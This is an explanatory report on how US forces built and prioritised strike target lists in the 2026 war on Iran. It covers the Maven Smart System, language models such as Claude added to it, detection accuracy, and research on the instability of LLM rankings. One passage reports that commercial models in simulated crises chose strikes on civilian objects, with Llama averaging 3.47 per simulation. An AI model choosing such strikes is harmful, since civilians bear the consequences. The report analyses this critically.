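# Generative AI and the ranking of US strike targets in the 2026 war on Iran

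## How US forces choose targets, and what the software did before chatbots

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a campaign of air and missile strikes against Iran. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is responsible for the Middle East, ran the American part, called Operation Epic Fury. On 12 March MIT Technology Review quoted an unnamed US defense official on a possible use of generative AI, which produces text or other content on request. The official said that someone might give a chatbot a list of possible targets and ask which to strike first, and that humans would check the answer.

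That remark concerned one step in a long process, much of which already ran on software when the war began. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count of 8 April cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

### From a commander's request to a tasking order

*AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, records that the US defines a target more narrowly than the alliance does. For the United States, a target is "an entity or object that performs a function for the threat" and that a commander may attack or act on in some other way. A target list is the set of targets a command has identified. A no-strike list holds protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces must not attack. Ranking means putting the targets on a list in order of strike priority. Analysts can find targets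 without ranking them and can rank targets that no commander has approved.

American doctrine separates the two kinds of list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), added a discussion of how they relate. A separate Joint Chiefs instruction, *CJCSI 3370.01*, gives procedures for vetting targets and removing them from a list.

The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* gives the fullest press account of how CENTCOM uses these lists. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reduces the process to six steps, which it credits to The Economist's Shashank Joshi. A longer version of the Defense One article, Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), names the staff directorates involved.

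1. A commander asks for options for a particular scenario. In the Iranian case this might be bombing nuclear sites or toppling the regime.
2. The intelligence directorate, J2 in military shorthand, builds a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. The no-strike lists sit in the same database.
3. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with munitions, for example bunker-busters for buried sites and satellite-guided bombs for buildings. Software has long helped here. It estimates the chance of destroying the target and the likely harm to civilians by simulating blast, heat and fragments, and it can lay the result over a map as a jagged shape that staff call a "splat".
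4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of a strike would be. The lawyer has no veto. As a former American commander told The Economist, "the ultimate lawyer is the commander", so at this step a person has to decide.
5. The strategy and plans directorate, J5, turns the material into a war plan.
6. The operations directorate, J3, breaks the plan down into air tasking orders, which typically look two days ahead.

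Staff rank targets during the last of the six steps, in the cycle that produces each day's tasking order, although none of the steps is called ranking. *Beyond Targeting*, a study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the cycle's official 72-hour timetable. The first 12 hours go to objectives and guidance. Between 60 and 36 hours before the day of the strikes, staff develop targets, nominate them and put them in order of priority, which produces the Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List. Work on weapons and aircraft overlaps with this and runs until 18 hours before the day of the strikes. Staff then need about six hours to write and send out the order.

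The prioritised list is the closest thing in official procedure to what the official described on 12 March. Its order matters because aircraft, crews, tankers and weapons are limited, and planners often cannot find the best match for every target. The list locks at 36 hours, and adding a target after that means pulling an aircraft off another one, which changes refuelling, escorts and timing throughout the plan. A separate procedure covers unforeseen targets, but it relies on a small number of aircraft held on alert. Commanders already wanted faster re-ranking during the Iraq war of 2003, when one of the study's two writers saw General Tommy Franks frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had newly become urgent.

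Staff have recently done most of the work of building the target list in Excel and PowerPoint. Separate commands often keep their own copies because classification rules and poor connections prevent them from sharing one file. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that new information may move a place from the target list to the no-strike list, and a planner who still has the old copy may send aircraft to it.

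The commander sets the aims at the start and decides on targets after hearing the lawyer. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One. The Economist reports that humans approve each one, except in extreme cases such as when air-defence systems face many incoming missiles at once. Neither article mentions a rule that a person must set the order of priority. If no such rule exists, software could rank the targets and the formal requirement of human approval would still be met.

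### Project Maven and Google's exit

AI came into this process through Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to apply AI to intelligence and targeting. The project first addressed a backlog of drone video from Iraq and Afghanistan. Drones had recorded more footage than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

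Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, proposed letting software do the first pass. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's history of the programme, describes how it began. A colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In the demonstration, a white dot appeared on the screen whenever the model detected a certain kind of object. This convinced the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, who approved the project in April 2017.

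The earlier software used computer vision, AI that labels objects in images or video and gives their positions. Unlike the chatbots described in the 2026 reports, a computer vision model of this kind cannot read a written question or explain an answer.

The software was first deployed at the end of 2017 in Somalia, where special operators found it useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it with a contractor's help, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of the detections were wrong.

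Google was one of Maven's early suppliers. In 2018 its employees protested when they learned of the work, and the company decided not to renew its contract. CSIS dates Google's withdrawal to that year, but Kraus reports that its algorithms kept supporting Maven in Afghanistan until the contract expired in 2019, and that another firm then maintained them until Apple bought that firm in early 2020.

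Palantir, a data-integration company whose software US forces had used in Afghanistan since 2011, gained most from the change. From 2018 it was one of a few organisations building a platform to show Maven's video, data and detections in one place. Its prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System (MSS), the map-based software in which US forces view intelligence and manage targets. News reports often call both the programme and the software "Maven", which can mislead because the programme also produces the vision models whose output MSS displays.

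In August 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a formation kept ready for rapid deployment, ran its first experiment with MSS. American soldiers struck a tank that an AI program had located and identified, which was the first such strike, according to a Bloomberg feature excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI warfare becomes real for US military with Project Maven* (2024). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test as a whole "did not go especially well".

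By May 2022 the corps was frequently passing Ukrainian forces "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets, each with a location, an elevation and a time. With Maven's help, it sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. By February 2024 CENTCOM was also using the vision models. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said the models had located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, and had helped narrow down targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria.

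### What users of the Maven Smart System saw

MSS collects many kinds of data and displays them on one map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, many in formats that older systems could not exchange. Cukor said in March 2026 that before such software, analysts had spent 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it.

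When a vision model finds a possible target in a satellite or drone feed, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Friendly forces and no-strike zones, including schools and hospitals, are outlined in blue, according to a summary of the system, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Users can therefore see no-strike zones while they look at a target, provided the no-strike list is correct.

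In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users also plan and order strikes with the software. They select a detected object, compare nearby aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and then watch its effect through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had earlier taken "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand.

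This workflow includes a different ranking from the one in the 12 March report. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes weapons for a strike and ranks them by measurable quantities after the user has chosen the target.

The evidence is less clear on whether MSS also ranked targets before language models were added. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, lists prioritising targets among the tasks soldiers practised in the exercises where they developed the software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write in their later study that MSS has already improved the development and prioritising of targets for ground fire. But Probasco left out details of the system because the military still uses it, and the public descriptions do not show whether the software worked out priorities itself or gave officers a shared list to sort. Even a shared list would save a good deal of time compared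 with the spreadsheets.

GZERO Media (2026), reporting Manson's account, puts the capacity of MSS before language models at around 1,000 targets a day.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The most quoted result for MSS comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series of the 18th Airborne Corps. General John Cogbill told an industry conference that the series started in 2020 as a test of taking in data from a wide area, using AI to identify possible targets, and passing them digitally to a unit that can fire (MeriTalk, 2024). *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) reports a December 2025 round in which troops shared targeting data through MSS while testing drones and defences against them.

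Probasco and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. She found that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The older cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. CSIS ties the achievement to the exercises of 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022.

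The comparison measures output for a given number of staff. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later CENTCOM, judged the developers' progress by the efficiency of targeting, and the published result uses the same measure. It includes no error rate, so readers can't tell how many of the objects the 20 people forwarded were what they appeared to be, how many real targets they missed, or whether the 2,000 had done better or worse on either count. The exercises would have made some of this hard to find out anyway, because they began with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets that had no families living nearby.

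The reduction in staff also depends on the task. According to The Economist, O'Callaghan said on a podcast after retiring that a classified study had found that a tenth of the usual staff could plan a campaign as large as the Iraq war with Palantir's system. That is a tenfold reduction, compared with a hundredfold one in the exercise. The two results are compatible because a targeting cell does only part of the planning for a war, but the smaller figure is probably the better guide to a campaign like the one against Iran.

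The exercise result led Army leaders to aim higher. They hoped firing units would eventually make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared the work without a break, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

### How often the detections were right

The figures on accuracy are old. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which ran in Military Times and Air Force Times, repeats Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The article does not separate objects the software missed from those it mislabelled. The difference matters greatly to people on the ground, because a lorry may be bombed if the software mislabels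 it, whereas a launcher it misses survives.

The drop in bad conditions fits what Manson found about the models' dependence on their training data. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Developers could repair such faults once someone noticed them. Probasco recounts that during the Scarlet Dragon work, soldiers saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed, went to the developers and quickly improved it.

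The software's errors can be hard to notice because its confidence estimates may not help. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting AI, separate from Maven, was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. In 2026 commanders told The Economist that the target banks built with Maven and similar tools are generally reliable and that each target carries a confidence level. A confidence level is useful only if someone has compared it with results, and the article cites no such comparison.

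The 2026 accounts by CSIS and The Economist do not contain a newer accuracy figure for Maven's detections either. CSIS writes that MSS's performance has improved dramatically since the 2024 assessment, but gives no rate. Vision models in general have improved since then, so the 60 percent figure probably understates what the software could do by the time of the war. The public record does not show by how much.

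Analysts had to confirm the models' labels and were supposed to catch the errors, but confirmation could go very fast. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Better detection would help only with some targets. A vision model can detect a vehicle that looks like a missile launcher, but much of a target list consists of buildings, and a barracks and a block of flats may look alike from above. A building's entry is therefore only as reliable as the last check on who uses it. Ranking does not correct an outdated entry, and may move it to the top of the list. Israeli forces, which have kept large target banks for longer than most, had this problem in Gaza. One analyst told The Economist that when strikes killed civilians, a review of the information often showed that Hamas had once used the building but had moved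 on, and families had moved in. The army rechecked its targets from time to time, but not often enough.

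## How language models entered the targeting software, 2023 to early 2026

From 2023, Palantir offered software that could answer written questions, which Maven's vision models could not do. It used large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large amounts of text to produce written responses. LLMs include Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. An LLM can rewrite a list of targets in a different order.

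### How a question reaches the model

According to CSIS, MSS uses LLMs through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). When Palantir presented AIP in April 2023, AI News (2023) reported that it could run models on any network, including classified ones, and connect them to classified data. Its security settings limit what a model can access.

An LLM's training data does not cover what is happening on a battlefield today. When an officer types a question, the platform therefore has to assemble a prompt, which is all the text the model receives, from standing instructions, the question and the records that seem relevant. The model returns text, which AIP can display as an answer or summary, or present as a proposed action, such as sending a drone.

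Detections from vision models can reach the LLM the same way. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which MSS took in detections from an outside AI system and let users ask about them in ordinary language. If a vision model mislabels a lorry as a missile launcher, an LLM that receives only the label has no information to correct it with.

CSIS, citing unpublished Palantir documents, lists three LLM tools. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask for analysis. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build, test and release functions that run on an LLM. An officer could presumably upload a target list to Threads and ask it to rank the targets, or a unit could build a Logic function that does this every morning. This is an inference from what the tools can do, because CSIS gives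 no example of anyone using them to rank targets.

Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, told Manson that LLMs can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action (proposed ways of carrying out a task). He said they can also find patterns over time in thousands of vision-model detections.

### From the first demonstration to the Maduro raid

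In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was evaluating LLMs in simulated conflicts, as Drinkall recounts in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). The colonel in charge said the military could deploy them "in the very near term". Several developers then prohibited military use of their models. OpenAI and Meta dropped their bans in 2024, and Google followed in 2025.

Claude reached classified networks in November 2024 through a partnership between Anthropic and Palantir. That month, Scale AI released Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model adapted for military planning. OpenAI's GPT-4o gained clearance for classified use in January 2025.

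It is harder to say when LLMs became part of MSS itself. Drinkall could only infer their use from the Pentagon's May 2024 MSS contract. The first clear public statement came from NATO, which bought its own version of the system in March 2025. NATO said in its announcement that recent upgrades had added LLMs, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). DefenseScoop quotes NATO's list of purposes, which included "intelligence fusion and targeting".

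The Pentagon also signed contracts directly with the developers, first with OpenAI in June 2025 and then with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in mid-July. Drinkall's summary of the July contracts includes planning and targeting among the tasks. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. The site is separate from MSS, but it let far more staff ask a chatbot work questions.

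On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to press reports, they used Claude in the operation through an unidentified Palantir system. CSIS's summary of these reports wrongly dates the capture to February and does not describe what Claude did. The episode is therefore evidence that the military used an LLM in a live operation, but not that it used one to choose or rank targets.

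### What Palantir's demonstrations show

Palantir's videos give the most detailed public view of how officers might work with these tools. WIRED reviewed several in March 2026. The best-known video dates from 2023 and follows an operator who monitors eastern Europe. The table combines three accounts of this scenario: *A Military Chatbot Can Create Battle Plans*, Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars*, and NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, which summarises WIRED's findings.

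| Step | What happens | AI at work | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | AIP reports unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite images | Detection software | The operator decides to look further |
| Details | The operator asks for more, and AIP shows a satellite image with an enemy tank marked | An LLM handles the request; an object-detection model finds the tank | None |
| Enemy unit | The operator asks what unit this might be, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion | An LLM, working from the pattern of equipment | The operator judges whether the answer is plausible |
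| Drone | AIP sends a surveillance drone, which streams video | An LLM handles the request | The operator orders the flight and confirms the tank |
| Options | The chatbot proposes an air strike, long-range artillery or a ground team | An LLM | The operator sends the options to a commander |
| Choice | The commander picks one | None | The commander decides |
| Preparation | AIP works out routes for troops and assigns equipment to jam enemy radio | AI in AIP, of a kind the accounts do not specify | The operator asks for the jamming |

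In this scenario the language model writes the list of options, and the commander will consider a fourth only if a person thinks of it. The model does not find the tank or choose the attack.

CSIS points out that the video showed features Palantir was still planning. It also ran on models that are now obsolete, the largest of which had 20 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Later videos used stronger models. In one from 2025, Claude writes an intelligence report on Operation Spider's Web, a Ukrainian drone attack. WIRED described a later demonstration in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generates five courses of action.

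In the accounts of these videos, no officer asks which of many targets to strike first, and the 2023 scenario has only one target.

### The claim of a fivefold gain

The need to rank targets grows with their number. In Manson's book, an unnamed NGA official claimed that LLMs made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a summary of an excerpt that WIRED published, gives these gains as daily totals, with US forces going from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and then to 5,000 with LLMs.

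Accounts of the book differ on what the 5,000 counts. Hvylya says it is targets hit, *Point, click, destroy* says it is targets the US can identify and hit, and GZERO Media says it is targets the system can process. The last reading fits the war best, because US forces struck about 340 targets a day, roughly a fifteenth of the claimed capacity. Manson herself cautioned in an interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that a high number of strikes is not necessarily due to AI.

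The only source for the claim is an anonymous official at an agency that helped run the programme. The published summaries do not explain how the gain was measured or which step became faster, and they give no error rate. But even if the true gain was much smaller, the software could probably supply more targets than the available aircraft could strike in a day, so someone would have to decide which to strike first.

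### Targets, weapons and courses of action

Reports that AI "prioritises" or "recommends" in MSS can refer to three different tasks.

A target's rank depends on what the commander wants to achieve, how much its loss would hurt the enemy, and how soon the chance to hit it will pass. In MSS, people did at least some of this ranking by hand. Hvylya reports that operators use a part of the system called Target Workbench to approve, reject and prioritize targets.

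The recommender in MSS ranks weapons after someone has picked a target, and it can do this without an LLM. Users can also check its output against events. If the software estimates that a jet will arrive in 14 minutes, for example, they can soon see whether it does.

Ranking courses of action means comparing whole plans, such as the air strike, the artillery and the ground team in the 2023 video. The LLM generated that list of plans. A model that ranks targets would normally start from a list that a command had already compiled.

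The remark of 12 March was about ranking targets, the task with the least public evidence of software use. Ranking is also the hardest task to check, because a commander who hits a radar station before a fuel depot never finds out how the war would have gone if the order had been reversed.

### How a language model puts a list in order

The traditional way to rank with software is a weighted score. Staff rate each target on a few qualities, multiply each rating by a weight and add up the results. An invented example is:

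priority = 0.5 × importance + 0.3 × urgency + 0.2 × ease of attack

Suppose a radar station has ratings of 8, 4 and 9 out of 10, and a mobile launcher has 6, 10 and 6, where the second rating is urgency. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the radar scores 7.0 and the launcher 7.2, so the launcher comes first. A commander can see that urgency made the difference. If she disagrees, she can change the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the radar then leads by 7.4 to 6.8. The formula may be a bad one, but anyone can inspect it, and the same ratings and weights always give the same order.

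An LLM has no fixed formula of this kind. It uses all the text in the prompt to calculate how probable each possible next word is, adds one word to its answer and repeats the calculation. The order of the targets therefore depends on the wording of the question, which records the prompt contains, how full those records are and the sequence in which they appear. If the software picks words partly at random, as chatbots usually do, the same prompt can produce different lists. A user can prompt the model to explain its order, but the model generates the explanation in the same way, and it may not match what actually determined the order.

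This flexibility is also why an officer might prefer an LLM. An LLM can work directly from a written intelligence report that a bridge will carry a convoy tonight, while a scoring formula can't use the report until someone turns it into a rating. Staff could also have an LLM propose the ratings and a formula add them up. They could then inspect the weights, though the ratings would still come from the model.

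### How stable the order is

The 2025 and 2026 studies of LLM rankings concern films, search results, patients and people who need housing. They can show what kinds of instability to look for in a target list, but not the error rate of a system in MSS.

The order of the input affects the ranking a good deal, at least for small models. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three models rank lists of 25 films or books for particular users. They showed each list in 20 different orders and removed all randomness from the calculation, so that only the input order could change the result. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged between 0.58 and 0.70, which means that two rankings disagreed about the order of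 45 to 63 of the 300 pairs in a list.

Bito and his co-authors also tried two remedies. Combining the rankings from three shuffled copies of a list raised tau to between 0.72 and 0.80. In the other method, they had the model pick only the top item, then removed it and reshuffled the rest before the next pick. This raised tau to between 0.76 and 0.83 but took 25 passes for a list of 25.

A command with few aircraft cares most about which targets rank high enough to be struck. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) trained five models to score search results, and the models did so almost equally well. When they reshuffled the documents, the sets that scored above a fixed threshold overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the model. A document's score also changed with the wording of the prompt and with the other documents in it. If the same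 is true of target lists, adding ten barracks to a list could change which of two radar stations ranks higher.

Longer lists seem to make the problem worse. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten models that pick one option from a list. They counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it in every order they tried. By this standard, OpenAI's model lost 2.2 percent of its average accuracy with 4 options and 55.8 percent with 151. Part of the increase comes from the test itself, because the researchers tried as many orders as there were options, which gave the model more chances to fail on longer lists. But several other models already got much worse at around 10 options.

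Answer position affects large models less when a question has one right answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer among four positions in a standard exam. The smallest model's accuracy varied by up to 57 percentage points, while GPT-5.2's varied by 2 to 8 points in English. Position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before they answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, leading models changed between 0.5 and 6.2 percent of their answers when the options moved, while small models changed 25 to 30 percent.

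Ranking targets has no answer key, however, and the leading models look less consistent on questions without one. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) had models choose which of two qualities a future update should improve. Swapping the order of the two options reversed the choice in 18.8 percent of cases for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and in 46.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The prompt allowed only a single letter as the answer, and a model that wrote out its reasoning first might well do better, as models did in the exam that Li and colleagues used. The result still suggests that exam scores are a poor guide to how a model will handle close calls between targets.

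Sorting items into grades, such as high, medium and low priority, may avoid some close calls, but the results can still depend on the order of the prompt. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), reversing the order in which the prompt listed the grades changed 8.5 percent of GPT-5.4's answers, the lowest rate among the models in that test. Moving the worked examples within the prompt had a larger effect, changing 13.5 percent of answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

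The closest civilian parallel to comparing a scoring formula with an LLM comes from homeless services in St. Louis, where the city uses a points system to rank households for scarce housing. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two LLMs compare the records of more than 1,500 households two at a time, built full rankings from the results, and then repeated the procedure. The correlation between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The LLM rankings also had almost no relation to the official scores. The questionnaire answers that most affected the order differed between runs, and sometimes the main factor was a question the household had left blank.

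This comparison is somewhat unfair to LLMs. The models were small, and each run used a different random 40 percent of the possible pairs, which alone would cause some disagreement between runs. The points system was stable almost by definition, since only ties could change its order. Researchers have also criticised the points system for bias and for oversimplifying people's needs, partly because they could see its questions and points.

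Pairwise comparison can also produce contradictions that don't show in the finished list. A model may put A above B, B above C, and C above A, and no ranking can satisfy all three judgments. A later study, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), counted such circles in rankings of households and emergency-room patients. For a long list, its measure of consistency is approximately 1 − 4r, where r is the share of all groups of three that form a circle. Deciding each pair by coin flip would give an r of one quarter and a consistency of zero. With the real records, r stayed about the same as the lists grew, although in a simple mathematical model it falls, because most pairs in a longer list are far apart and easy to judge. More comparisons made repeated runs agree better. The model with the fewest circles was never the one whose runs agreed best, so a tester who checks only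 one of the two properties could pick the wrong model.

A ranking can also be consistent and wrong. *ALLMTS* (2026) ran an LLM ten times on 50 medical cases to judge how urgent each was. Its answers were mostly consistent, but it got 12 of the 50 cases wrong in all ten runs, usually by overrating the urgency. A more structured system that the researchers built around an LLM had no cases that it got wrong in all ten runs. An officer who repeats a question and gets the same target list has therefore learned little about whether the list is right.

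Ranking the targets a second time may not show whether the list is stable. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) measured how much small models' rankings of 20 items changed when the items were listed in a different order. That change was a poor predictor of how much the rankings varied across four new orders, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.28.

Added or dropped targets are easier to catch, because a simple program can compare the LLM's output with the original list. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study that had models select genes from a table, Claude often returned ranked lists made up largely of genes that were not in the table. ChatGPT and Gemini did not do this. The study also found that small changes in wording altered which genes the models selected, and comparing the lists would not reveal that.

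The choice of model also matters. CSIS reports that Claude had powered the LLM features of MSS until early 2026, when a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon put its future there in doubt. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that the company's products would probably connect to other LLMs. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 made the military decisions. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. These were ordinary commercial models, and they chose from a wide range of actions rather than from a list that lawyers and analysts had checked. Still, differences this large suggest that replacing one model with another could change the order of targets, even with the same list and the same question.

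## What the press reported about AI and targets in the first days of the war

The first report that US forces were using Claude in the war on Iran appeared within hours of the first strikes. Several other news organisations followed over the next eleven days, and one of them reported that the software had ranked targets. Nearly all the detail came from anonymous sources.

### The reports in order

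The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) came out on 28 February, just after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. It cited "people familiar with the matter" who said CENTCOM used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. CENTCOM declined to comment on the systems in its operation. The headline tied Claude to the strikes, but the sources described CENTCOM's general use of it. They did not connect it with any particular strike or explain what "target identification" involved.

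Others soon dropped this distinction. On 4 March the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson credited the Journal with reporting that CENTCOM had used Claude for the same three tasks "during the strikes on the country", although the headline of her column, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), rightly left its exact role open. The evidence that forces used Claude in some way during the attack is stronger. Axios also reported this, according to AllSides' *US military reportedly used Claude in Iran strikes despite Trump's ban* (2026), and two sources in OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* confirmed that forces had used it over the first weekend and were still doing so.

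The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* gave a much stronger account. Three people familiar with the Maven Smart System said it was helping with real-time targeting and prioritising targets. Two of them said that during planning before the war, "Maven, powered by Claude," suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and prioritised the targets by importance. Only one person said that Maven and Claude together were speeding up the campaign, turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations, and evaluating strikes afterwards.

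The Post's passage about hundreds of targets was in print by 4 March, when the blogger Reece (2026) quoted it, eight days before MIT Technology Review published the official's remark. The official described how someone might use a chatbot to rank a list of targets that people had supplied. The Post's two sources made a stronger claim, that a named product had already suggested both targets and their order in preparation for this war.

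According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Guardian reported that Palantir's system also takes weapon stocks and past performance into account when it recommends weapons, and that it uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

CENTCOM first spoke on the record about its use of AI in a Bloomberg report published on 5 March, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). Captain Timothy Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, said that AI did the initial screening of incoming data and generated "points of interest" for analysts. American officers had used that phrase for possible targets in Ukraine, so Hawkins may have confirmed that AI was proposing targets. However, he refused to name the tools, said that they did not make targeting decisions, and did not mention ranking. Unnamed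 people told Manson that Claude was among the language models installed on MSS and had become central to the operations.

In a longer report about a week into the war, the Journal said AI tools were helping to gather intelligence, select targets, plan bombing missions and assess damage. The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support* summarises that report. The Journal credited machine vision with finding large numbers of targets quickly, and described users asking follow-up questions, such as where to find every missile launcher near a hospital.

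According to an article from The Independent on Newswav, NBC News reported on 11 March, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the military was using Palantir's AI systems to identify potential targets for air strikes. The NBC wording quoted by Common Dreams mentions identifying targets but not ranking them.

On the same day, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in a video that AI tools could cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026) quotes him as adding that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. That promise covers both the choice of targets and the timing of strikes, but it doesn't rule out software proposing both.

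The Journal, the Post, Bloomberg and NBC all withheld their sources' names, so the same few people may have spoken to more than one outlet. A source described as "familiar with the system" could be an officer who uses it every day or an official who once sat through a briefing. The most specific claim about ranking comes from two people cited by one newspaper.

### How many targets US forces struck

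Several reports mentioned the AI alongside a large number. The Post opened by saying that the military had used its most advanced AI ever "in order to strike a blistering 1,000 targets" in 24 hours, as reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). A reader could easily take the 1,000 as a measure of what the software had done.

The numbers come from the military. The Jerusalem Post reported CENTCOM's first daily totals. At a briefing on 2 March, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a slightly higher figure for the first day, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Later totals come from Cooper and from successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

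| Date | Targets struck since 28 February | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March (24 hours) | 900, or more than 1,000 by Caine's count | The Jerusalem Post; U.S. Army |
| 2 March (48 hours) | 1,200 | The Jerusalem Post |
| 3 March (72 hours) | 1,700 | The Jerusalem Post |
| 4 March (100 hours) | Nearly 2,000 | Washington Examiner |
| 5 March | More than 2,000 | Manson |
| 11 March | More than 5,500 | DefenseScoop |
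| 12 March | About 6,000 | U.S. Central Command |
| 28 March | More than 11,000 | U.S. Central Command |
| 6 April | More than 13,000 | U.S. Central Command |

Some later accounts, including O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), give 13,000 as the total after one month. CENTCOM's own figures date that total to more than a week later.

By CENTCOM's count, forces struck 900 targets on the first day and 300 on the second. They averaged about 500 a day between 4 and 11 March, and little more than 200 a day between 28 March and 6 April.

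It is also unclear what counts as one target. Forces used just over 2,000 munitions on nearly 2,000 targets in the first 100 hours, or about one per target. This suggests that CENTCOM was counting single buildings, launchers or ships, since a whole base would usually take more than one munition.

Comparisons with earlier wars are even less reliable. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS. Cooper said the first day was nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces did not have MSS in 2003, so the two comparisons can hardly both be right unless Cooper was measuring something other than targets.

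### Why the count does not measure the AI's work

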